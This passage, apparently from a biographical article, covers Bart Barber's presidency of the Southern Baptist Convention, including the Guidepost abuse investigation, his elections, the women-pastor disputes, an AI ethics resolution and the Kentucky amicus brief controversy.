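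Guidepost Solutions' *Report of the Independent Investigation* (2022) describes almost two decades in which survivors and others reported abusers to the Executive Committee and met "resistance, stonewalling, and even outright hostility". A few senior staff members and outside lawyers controlled the response, and their overriding concern was to protect the SBC from lawsuits. One of the lawyers advised staff not to ask for details, in case knowing more created a legal duty to act. The staff did not pass the reports on to the committee's trustees, many of whom told investigators they had never heard of them.

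Since 2007 a staff member had also kept a list of accused ministers. The latest version had 703 names, and the staff believed that 409 of them had belonged to SBC churches at some point. Much of the material was already public, since it came from news reports, including reports of arrests. But the investigators found no sign that anyone had checked whether the men were still in ministry. When the investigators checked, they found nine who seemed to be, two of them connected to SBC churches.

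The committee mistreated survivors as well as neglecting them. August Boto, its general counsel, wrote in an email that the attention to abuse was "a satanic scheme to completely distract us from evangelism". In 2019 Baptist Press, which the committee runs, altered the account of Jennifer Lyell, an executive at an SBC agency, so that her abuse by a former professor read like a consensual affair. The news service took months to retract the article and apologize. Johnny Hunt, SBC president from 2008 to 2010, was also accused of sexually assaulting another pastor's wife in 2010, and investigators found the allegation credible.

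Guidepost recommended a permanent body to oversee reform, a database of known offenders, a fund for survivors and limits on nondisclosure agreements. Churches would not be required to use the database.

### Barber's answer

Barber read the whole document and published his response on May 25. Committee staff had repeatedly told survivors that local church autonomy prevented the SBC from acting. Barber (2022) replied that the staff had misunderstood the doctrine and, in some cases, seemed to have misrepresented it.

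Barber wrote that autonomy is "a theological concept, not a legal device". The committee's lawyers were defending the legal argument that nobody could sue the national body for what happened in a local church. They feared that advising or criticizing churches would weaken this argument. Over time, people came to treat the legal strategy as the doctrine. But the doctrine had never stopped churches from advising or criticizing one another, or from breaking off fellowship. Southern Baptists could therefore answer survivors' letters, tell the truth about Lyell, investigate churches accused of recklessness and expel those that persisted in employing abusers. Barber included himself among the guilty, writing, "I wish that I had listened more quickly and more carefully."

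In an essay for the Biblical Recorder, Barber (2022) drew on the Second London Confession, a Baptist statement of faith more than 340 years old. It says churches may send messengers to consider disputes, including those in which a church has injured a member. The messengers may give advice and report it to all the churches concerned, but they can't impose a decision. Barber concluded that the SBC doesn't grant churches their autonomy and can't accidentally take it away, because it has no means of seizing a church's property or firing its pastor. If SBC leaders ignored a cry for help, he argued, they had "chosen to be obtuse" for some reason other than church autonomy.

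Guidepost's evidence on one episode strongly supports him. In 2008 the Executive Committee rejected a proposed database of offenders, citing church autonomy, although its own outside counsel had written a memo on how to build one without violating Baptist polity. Barber had less support for his prediction that the SBC could do all he proposed without losing its legal protection. He admitted that he was not a lawyer, and judges would have the final say. He also had no patience with Southern Baptists who wanted to throw out the findings because Guidepost had publicly supported LGBT pride month.

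Barber's emphasis later shifted. *Bart Barber, The SBC, And Abuse* (Wallace, 2024) quotes an interview in which he said investigators had searched hard for any case where the SBC or its Executive Committee had learned of abuse and not reported it, or had helped an abuser continue. He said they had found none. Wallace called this "technically true". It is a much narrower standard than the one Barber used in May 2022, when he blamed officials for deliberately helping as little as possible.

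### Anaheim, June 2022

At the annual meeting on June 14, Barber received 3,258 of 6,847 votes (47.58 percent) in the first round. He needed a majority, so messengers voted again. In the runoff he beat Ascol 3,401 to 2,172 (60.87 percent to 38.88 percent), according to Baptist Press' *Barber elected SBC president after runoff* (2022). He gained only 143 votes between the rounds, and his share rose so much largely because 1,260 fewer people voted.

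The same day, messengers approved a database of abusers and a new task force to carry out reforms. Supporters of reform saw Barber's election as part of the same victory. Glenn Nicolas, a California pastor who voted for Ascol, feared the reforms would encroach on churches' independence and told Christianity Today that the day's results felt "like a stone in my shoe". At a press conference, Barber said every way he had served Southern Baptists had left scars, but that "this family of churches is worth it".

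### The first year

Barber's first big task was to choose the Abuse Reform Implementation Task Force. He named nine members in August, with Marshall Blalock, a South Carolina pastor, as chair. The members included Todd Benkert, the Indiana pastor whose appeal from the floor had brought the Guidepost investigation to a vote in 2021. Benkert's appointment fit what Barber had said about choosing people who shared the messengers' intent. Barber also promised a group of consultants that would include survivors and one person who had been falsely accused of abuse.

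The task force had a one-year term, which messengers could renew. According to *Barber names abuse task force members* (Barkley, 2022), it was to oversee the proposed Ministry Check website, advise SBC agencies and any state conventions that asked for help, and find an outside firm to establish the facts when someone accused a church of mishandling abuse. Send Relief, the SBC's relief agency, provided $3 million for the first year and another $1 million toward care for survivors.

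The original plan had the task force work from Guidepost's recommendations, but messengers replaced these with "best practices in keeping with Southern Baptist church polity". Barber was also careful about the limits of his appointees' power. He said that only the messengers could adopt the task force's proposals and only the churches could put them into practice. "We can only be successful as we earn their confidence and supply their needs," he said.

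That same month, SBC leaders revealed that the Justice Department was investigating several of the denomination's main bodies. Barber said he was cooperating. He told the Associated Press reporter Ross (2022), in *Amid crises, rural roots anchor Southern Baptists' president*, that the abuse crisis was not his reason for running but that finding solutions to it was now his top priority.

Barber reached his largest audience on October 9, when CBS broadcast a 13-minute interview with him on 60 Minutes. In the transcript, CBS News' *Southern Baptist Convention President Bart Barber on Trump, abortion, sex abuse*, he corrects Anderson Cooper's remark that officials had ignored survivors. "That's not a strong enough word," he said, because some officials had also attacked survivors and questioned their motives. He added that he was president because the churches disagreed with that behavior.

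Most of the interview was about politics. Barber said Joe Biden had legitimately won the 2020 election. Ryan Burge, a political scientist, told CBS that this was "a big deal" when 60 percent of white evangelicals believed otherwise. Barber had refused to vote for Donald Trump in 2016, calling him "demonstrably evil", but voted for him in 2020, partly because of Trump's record on abortion and sentencing reform. He rejected Christian nationalism as contrary to 400 years of Baptist history, arguing that governments that enforce a religion end up persecuting people like him. Asked about a ten-year-old girl who had been raped, he said that making her carry the pregnancy to term was horrible but preferable to killing someone else.

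Barber would not say how he would vote in 2024. He explained that in 2016 he had spoken only for himself, but now 50,000 churches "are represented by me when I speak". This is in some tension with his view that a president cannot speak for autonomous churches, though he treated representing them as a reason to say less.

The Biblical Recorder reported that several Southern Baptist leaders praised the interview. But Christa Brown, the survivor and advocate who had been skeptical of Barber's 2016 resolution, wrote on Twitter that even if he was completely sincere, he was working within "a deeply toxic, survivor-unfriendly system" that had not made amends (Washington Times, 2022). Barber could not deliver what she was asking for on his own because the president has so few powers.

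Johnny Hunt's return to ministry showed how few those powers were. In November four pastors announced that Hunt had completed a restoration program and was ready to preach again. Barber responded on November 30 with *A Statement on Johnny Hunt's "Restoration"*. He began with the evidence, noting that a counseling minister and three other witnesses had partly corroborated the woman's account. Hunt had first denied any contact with her and later admitted a "brief but improper" relationship. (Hunt denies abusing anyone, and he later sued the SBC and Guidepost for naming him, according to The Roys Report.)

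Barber wrote, "I would permanently 'defrock' Johnny Hunt if I had the authority to do so." He did not have that authority, and the four pastors had no authority to restore Hunt. Southern Baptists generally hold that the power to ordain belongs to a congregation, and there was no indication that any of the four men's churches had approved the process. Barber called the group a council of pastors, assembled with the accused man's consent, and said that Baptist polity had no such body. The convention's real opinion was in the resolutions its messengers had passed, including the 2021 statement that sexual abuse permanently disqualifies a pastor. One of the four had compared Hunt to the wounded traveler in the parable of the Good Samaritan. Barber answered that the wounded person was the woman, whom none of them had mentioned, and that he believed her.

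The argument left the panel without any official standing, but churches could still invite Hunt to preach.

### New Orleans, June 2023

SBC presidents customarily run unopposed for their second year. Only one sitting president had faced a challenger since the late 1980s, according to Religion News Service's *SBC messengers reelect Texas pastor Bart Barber to a second term* (2023), and that was a decade earlier. Mike Stone, a Georgia pastor with close ties to the Conservative Baptist Network, broke with this custom in April 2023 when he challenged Barber. Stone had narrowly lost to Litton in 2021.

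Stone objected mainly to how the SBC was handling abuse. He wanted leaders to care for victims but also to follow "scriptural principles of due process" before they published accusations, and he thought local churches should deal with abuse themselves. He also attacked the cost. The investigation and the lawsuits that followed had drained the Executive Committee's reserves, and its auditors called its finances unsustainable, which Stone said "should be unacceptable."

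Stone also had a personal stake in the dispute. Russell Moore, a former head of the SBC's public policy agency, had accused him of stonewalling abuse reform, and Guidepost's report included the accusation. Stone called the allegations slanderous and sued Moore in 2021, but dropped the suit two months later. Baptist Press' *Bart Barber to be renominated as convention president* (2023) also compared the candidates' giving. Stone's church gave nothing through the Cooperative Program, a shared fund, in 2022, though it sent $36,000 directly to the International Mission Board. Barber's church gave $108,276 through the program, with less than half the income of Stone's.

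The financial complaint was the hardest to dismiss because it came from the committee's own auditors and did not depend on anyone's view of Guidepost. But messengers had ordered the investigation themselves, and much of the expense came from what investigators found and from lawsuits over it.

Willy Rice, whose withdrawal had opened the way for Barber a year earlier, nominated Stone, telling messengers that "a cancel culture has replaced a gospel culture" in the SBC. Jarrett Stephens, a Houston pastor whom Barber had put on the abuse task force, nominated Barber, saying that giving was up and that Barber had earned a second term. Barber said he was running to continue his work, including the response to abuse, and to leave the convention healthier than he had found it, as Flynn (2023) reported in *Barber re-elected SBC president in New Orleans*.

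On June 13, Barber won by 7,531 votes to 3,458, or 68.38 percent to 31.40 percent. Candidates backed by the Conservative Baptist Network had now lost three years running. Almost twice as many people voted as in the Anaheim runoff, and Barber's share was more than seven points higher.

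## The second term, 2023-2024, and its aftermath

### Saddleback and the Law Amendment

The messengers who re-elected Barber in June 2023 also had to rule on the removal of Saddleback Church in Southern California, which had been the SBC's second-largest congregation. Saddleback had named a woman, Stacie Wood, as teaching pastor, and in February the Executive Committee removed it along with four other churches that had women pastors. Saddleback appealed to the messengers, as did Fern Creek Baptist Church in Louisville, Kentucky, which had had a woman pastor for three decades. These were probably the first churches the SBC had expelled for having women pastors, as Smith and Bharath reported in *Southern Baptists refuse to take back megachurch because it has women pastors*.

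Rick Warren, Saddleback's retired founder and the author of the bestseller *The Purpose Driven Life*, had three minutes to make his case. He told the messengers that nobody was asking them to change their theology. He asked them to act like earlier Southern Baptists, who had "agreed to disagree on dozens of doctrines" for a common mission, according to Christianity Today. Linda Barnes Popham, Fern Creek's pastor, made a similar argument. Albert Mohler, president of Southern Baptist Theological Seminary in Louisville, replied for the Executive Committee that having women as pastors was a question of biblical authority, so churches could not differ on it.

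Messengers upheld Saddleback's removal by 9,437 votes to 1,212 (88.46 percent) and Fern Creek's by 9,700 to 806 (91.85 percent), according to Baptist Courier's *2023 SBC* (2023). Before officials announced the results, Barber asked messengers for restraint, saying that churches sometimes have members who go through a biblical divorce, "but we don't throw divorce parties at our church". Religion News Service's *Ouster of Saddleback and Fern Creek from SBC over women pastors is affirmed* (2023) reports mostly silence, with a little muted applause.

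Popham said afterwards that she had thought more Southern Baptists still supported the autonomy of the local church. As Barber understood the doctrine, Fern Creek had lost none of its autonomy. It kept its pastor and its property, and he had argued a year earlier that churches were always free to break off fellowship with one another. Warren objected on more practical grounds, saying it was "not really smart" to expel willing churches while the SBC was losing half a million members a year.

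The same meeting took up a broader proposal from Mike Law, a pastor in Arlington, Virginia, to have the constitution rule out churches that had a woman as "a pastor of any kind". Juan Sanchez, a pastor in Austin, Texas, suggested wording it positively, so the text became a requirement that churches have "only men as any kind of pastor or elder". The words "any kind" were important in both versions because Southern Baptists already agreed that a woman could not be senior pastor but disagreed about churches that had women in assistant roles.

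Law said the change would bring clarity and avoid leaving the matter to committees. Bob Bender, a Colorado pastor, asked how it reflected on Southern Baptists that they were "slow on the take" over the sexual abuse of women but "quick on the draw" to disqualify women from lesser pastoral jobs, according to Baptist Standard's *SBC approves amendment limiting pastorate to men* (2023). Messengers voted by raising their ballots, and *SBC in Focus* reports that the proposal won the required two-thirds majority. It then had to pass again in 2024.

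Barber agreed with Law's theology but opposed his amendment. He explained why in a nearly 90-minute conversation in January 2024 with Heath Lambert, pastor of First Baptist Church in Jacksonville, Florida. Baptist Standard's *Barber discusses sexual abuse, Law amendment* (2024) gives two reasons. The SBC could already remove churches over women pastors, as the votes in New Orleans had shown. The amendment could also apply to a church that believed only men should be pastors but had a woman on staff with "pastor" in her title, even though she did not oversee the church. Barber thought messengers should "pray about it and sort that out" case by case.

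But messengers rarely see such cases, as Barber said in the same conversation. He called it "a nightmare" to give the eight or ten people on the Credentials Committee a vague standard to apply, since most of their decisions would never reach the floor. He argued that the constitution was vague on purpose, so that the convention could decide. Without the amendment, though, the committee would keep applying the vague standard, and messengers would vote only when a church appealed. Law's proposal would have let messengers settle at least part of the rule in advance. Barber had appointed a Cooperation Group to study the problem after messengers called for a clearer definition of "friendly cooperation", the SBC's term for good standing.

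In May 2024 Barber announced a proposed rule that would stop messengers from ending any debate before it had run for 12 minutes. Burk (2024), in *SBC Messengers Should Retain Their Right To End Debate*, objected and suspected that the proposal was aimed at the Law Amendment. He soon added a correction saying this suspicion was wrong. The proposal was a change for Barber, who in 2022 had defended the messengers' right to cut a debate short, even when he was the one speaking.

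The debate in Indianapolis on June 12, 2024, lasted about ten minutes. Spence Shelton, a pastor in Charlotte, North Carolina, argued, as Barber had, that the existing mechanism worked. Messengers had just used it again to remove First Baptist Church of Alexandria, Virginia, a congregation older than the SBC. Ryan Fullerton, a Louisville pastor, said that the amendment concerned only the office of pastor and did not threaten women in roles such as children's minister. Law spoke last and moved to end the discussion. Baptist Press' *Law Amendment falls short at SBC meeting in Indianapolis* (2024) reports that the amendment received 5,099 of 8,298 votes, or 61.45 percent. It fell 433 votes short of the two-thirds it needed.

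### The resolution on artificial intelligence

Messengers in New Orleans also adopted a resolution titled *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. It starts from the belief that God made human beings in his image, so their worth doesn't depend on what they can do and won't diminish when machines surpass them at some tasks. It holds that only humans are moral agents, so they are responsible for how they build and use these tools. The resolution asks civic, industry and government leaders to develop and regulate AI with "the utmost care and discernment", but doesn't propose any particular law or limit. It asks users to be honest and not to exploit others for unjust gain or power. It also urges Southern Baptists to help shape the technology before it has changed their churches and communities.

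The Resolutions Committee brought the AI resolution to the floor. Kristen Ferguson, the committee's vice chair and a professor at Gateway Seminary, said the members had debated whether the time was right and decided it was because generative AI had spread over the previous six months. Jason Thacker, who studied technology for the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, advised them. A spokesperson for the commission said the SBC was the first national denomination to adopt a definitive statement on the ethics of AI, as McWhorter (2023) reported in *SBC messengers adopt 'historic' resolution on the ethics of AI*. The Biblical Recorder (2023) reported that the resolution was believed to be the first official statement on AI from any faith group. That claim is too broad, because the commission had issued its own statement of principles in 2019, which the resolution quotes.

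The resolution is evidence of what the messengers thought about AI, and says nothing about Barber's own views.

### The Kentucky brief

Four months after his re-election, Barber learned from a news story that he had put the SBC against an abuse survivor in a court case. Samantha Killary's adoptive father, a Louisville police officer, had abused her for years when she was a child and was convicted. In 2018 she sued several others, including the police department, saying they had known about the abuse and done nothing. She also says she told a youth pastor at her Southern Baptist church, who didn't act.

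She sued nine years after the last alleged abuse, but Kentucky law at the time allowed only five. In 2021, while the case was on appeal, the state legislature extended the limit and let victims sue "non-perpetrators", meaning people and institutions that had failed to protect them. The Kentucky Supreme Court had to decide whether the new law could revive a claim that had already expired.

The SBC, its Executive Committee, Southern Seminary and the denomination's publisher, Lifeway Christian Resources, submitted an amicus brief arguing that the law should not apply retroactively. None was a party to Killary's case, but all four were defendants in another Kentucky abuse suit that the ruling could affect. Hardly anyone noticed the brief until the Louisville Courier-Journal reported on it on October 24, 2023. Accounts of the filing date differ. *Why Southern Baptists are Furious Over a Sex Abuse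 Case in Kentucky* (Graham, 2023) gives April 2023, while the Baptist and Reflector gives August 2022.

Barber at first thought he knew nothing about the brief, then found the email in which he had approved it. *Statement Regarding the Convention's Amicus Brief* (Barber, 2023), published on October 30, describes in detail the day he approved it, August 9, 2022. He was in Nashville for the orientation of new Executive Committee members, a day after naming his abuse task force, and was answering angry questions about one of his appointments. Later that afternoon he had to tell the heads of the SBC's agencies about the Justice Department investigation. At 1:30 p.m. the SBC's lawyers emailed him the brief and recommended joining it. The filing deadline was that day, so he had a little over three hours to decide. He read the brief in snatches during the meetings, agreed to join it and forgot about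 it.

Barber couldn't remember exactly what he had been thinking, but he knew that he usually asked whether a legal document was honest and whether the SBC could take the position in good faith. He now thought he should have asked for a meeting and found out about Killary. "I did, in fact, wind up hurting survivors by what I did," he wrote, and he feared that he had damaged his credibility "perhaps irreparably".

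Barber took full responsibility but also doubted that the decision had been his to make, because the Executive Committee's interim chief executive had already decided to join the brief. Barber thought the committee's decision bound a president as much as a vote of the messengers did, but the committee had never voted. Mike Keahbone, an Oklahoma pastor who sat on both the committee and Barber's task force, told Graham that nobody had informed the members of the lawyers' plans. Barber had therefore deferred to a staff executive and his lawyers rather than to the representatives the churches had chosen. Less than three months before he approved the brief, he had criticized the committee's staff for letting a legal strategy determine how the SBC treated survivors.

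He remained undecided about time limits on lawsuits, calling them "a mixed bag". He agreed that they could obstruct justice. But he wrote that abusers sometimes sued the SBC for defamation, and that time limits on those suits made Ministry Check, the planned database of abusive ministers, possible. This argument does little to justify the brief, since a legislature can give abuse victims more time to sue without extending the deadline for defamation claims.

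Lively, Woodson and Thigpen (2023), three survivors who had been working with SBC leaders on reform, had already called the brief "disgusting" in *SBC Sexual Abuse Survivors Joint Statement 2023*. They said the SBC had sided against a survivor to protect itself from future lawsuits, and they quoted a 2019 resolution in which messengers asked that time limits not "unduly protect" abusers or the people who enabled them. They also wanted to see how much the SBC had spent defending itself against survivors, to compare it with spending on reform.

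People involved in the SBC's abuse reforms said in their own statement that the brief had been submitted without their knowledge or approval (Baptist Press' *Statement from Leaders, Advisors and Advocates in the Southern Baptist Convention* (2023)). The Executive Committee's officers defended the brief, saying it concerned "a discrete legal issue", according to The Pathway, and denied that it was lobbying against longer time limits. Barber's apology didn't satisfy Christa Brown, the survivor and advocate, who asked what he would do to undo the harm. Baptist News Global noted that he had said nothing about withdrawing the brief.

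The court ruled against Killary on February 15, 2024, holding that once the time limit had expired, the legislature was "powerless to restart the clock". According to Graham, the SBC had argued in its brief that legislators never intended the law to be retroactive. The court's reasoning was broader and made their intentions irrelevant. Justice Angela Bisig, who dissented in part, thought the legislature had clearly meant to revive old claims and had the power to do so, according to Wingfield (2024), in *Kentucky Supreme Court denies abuse victim's plea, siding with four SBC entities*.

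### Last months in office

In the January 2024 conversation with Lambert, Barber said Guidepost had found no instance of the SBC or its Executive Committee failing to report abuse. He put most of the blame on individual churches, many of which hadn't known what to do. He said his own seminary had taught him "nothing" about handling abuse. But he also said that SBC leaders had not wanted to hear from survivors and had mistreated some who came forward.

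Wallace replied that this was true only of the committee as a whole. He pointed to a memo from about 2008 in Guidepost's report. A church employee who believed his pastor was in a relationship with a 14-year-old girl had called the committee's office. An outside lawyer advised the staff not to ask for details and to tell the caller to ask a lawyer whether he had a duty to report it. Barber's claim therefore depends on separating the Executive Committee from the staff who answered its phones. That is fair to the trustees, many of whom never heard about such calls, but it is less convincing as a defense of the institution, because a caller had no other way to reach it.

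Barber gave his final address as president in Indianapolis on June 11, 2024. He preached on Romans 15, which tells the strong to bear the weaknesses of others, and applied it to arguments among Southern Baptists. Some people enjoy debate, he said, but God required them to accept those who had failed to understand the truth. They did not have to compromise, but they did have to deliver unwelcome news lovingly. He called abuse prevention "an ongoing war with predators" who study every safeguard, so even existing solutions would have to adapt, according to Thornton (2024) in *SBC 2024*. He also mentioned a couple from his church who were about to become missionaries, and said such a small congregation could hardly have sent them without the Cooperative Program.

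In *Abundance Mindset*, an interview the Southern Baptist Texan published as he left office, Barber said that prominence had exposed his weaknesses to others and to himself. He said he had prayed regularly for two years that God would keep him from doing anything foolish that hurt the SBC, and that God "has answered that prayer most days."

Clint Pressley, a North Carolina pastor who supported the Law Amendment, won the election to succeed Barber after three rounds of voting among six candidates. Pressley's church had recently reported a volunteer to the police over abuse allegations, and he credited the task force's materials with guiding its response. "We would not have known what to do," he said, according to Christianity Today's *Southern Baptists' Nuanced Divides on Display at Annual Meeting* (2024).

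### What became of the reforms

The task force never produced the database. In New Orleans, it had announced a website, and messengers gave it another year, but it still had to add names and settle what "credibly accused" meant. The SBC later disbanded the group and handed its work to the Executive Committee. At a news conference in early 2025, Jeff Iorg, the committee's president, said of Ministry Check, "At this point, it's not a focus for us." In March he told Keener that the SBC had not found a way to make the database legally safe or to insure itself against the risk (*Iorg says abuser database delayed by legal hurdles*, 2025). The SBC would direct churches to existing criminal databases and teach them to run better background checks.

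Jeff Dalrymple, who leads the committee's abuse prevention work, argued that listing people whom no court had judged would invite defamation suits without guaranteeing that children would be safer. The risk is real, since two men named in Guidepost's report have sued the SBC. But criminal databases omit offenders who were never charged, and these offenders can move to churches that know nothing about them. The 2019 Texas law that Barber helped start covers private warnings between employers, so it only partly fills this gap.

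Iorg and Dalrymple mainly cited worries about lawsuits and insurance, rather than church autonomy, which SBC officials had raised as an objection for years. Todd Benkert, whose appointment to the task force had caused Barber a lot of trouble, resigned in 2023 because he sensed there would be no database. He considers some of the concerns about cost, liability and Baptist polity legitimate, but told Gilani (2026), in *'The SBC is dead to me'*, that some people had made no effort to solve them and that "the concern alone was enough to halt the momentum."

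The Justice Department dropped its investigation in 2025. Jack Graham, a Texas megachurch pastor and former SBC president, called the abuse crisis a "hoax". On June 9, 2026, messengers in Orlando elected Willy Rice president by 5,217 votes to 3,821 (Smietana, 2026, *Willy Rice, Florida pastor and abuse crisis skeptic, elected SBC president*). Rice had nominated Barber's opponent in 2023. Wingfield (2026), in *Conservative reformers win SBC presidency*, called Rice the first candidate in 35 years to win by running against the SBC's leadership from the right.

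Rice says that churches should report suspected crimes and care for victims, but denies a systemic cover-up. He called the Guidepost report a "snipe hunt", a search for something that doesn't exist. His opponent, Josh Powell, also thought talk of a crisis was exaggerated. Skeptics point out that the 2019 newspaper investigation found about 380 accused leaders and volunteers over two decades, in a denomination with more than 40,000 churches. Advocates reply that those were only the publicly recorded cases. In *Once roiled by sexual abuse issue, Southern Baptist leadership now downplays its extent*, Smith (2026) compares them with a study of the Catholic Church that had access to internal files and found accusations against about 4 percent of priests. Nobody has made a comparable count for Southern Baptists, so the 380 cases can't show how common abuse was. They also have little to do with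 Guidepost's main finding, which was about how officials treated people who reported abuse.

The day after Rice's election, messengers voted again on women pastors. An amendment like Law's had failed in Dallas in 2025. The new version, sponsored by Mohler, excludes any church that affirms, appoints or endorses a woman in "the office or function" of a pastor, "specifically preaching to the assembled congregation". Because it covers what a woman does, it partly answers Barber's worry about women who have the title without the job. It also goes further than Law's text by naming preaching. Only Doug Mize, a South Carolina pastor, spoke against it, saying "What we have already works", as Barber had argued two years earlier. The amendment passed by 6,028 votes to 2,026 and needs another two-thirds majority in 2027 to take effect, according to Smith (2026), in *Southern Baptists vote to advance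 a formal ban on churches with women pastors*.
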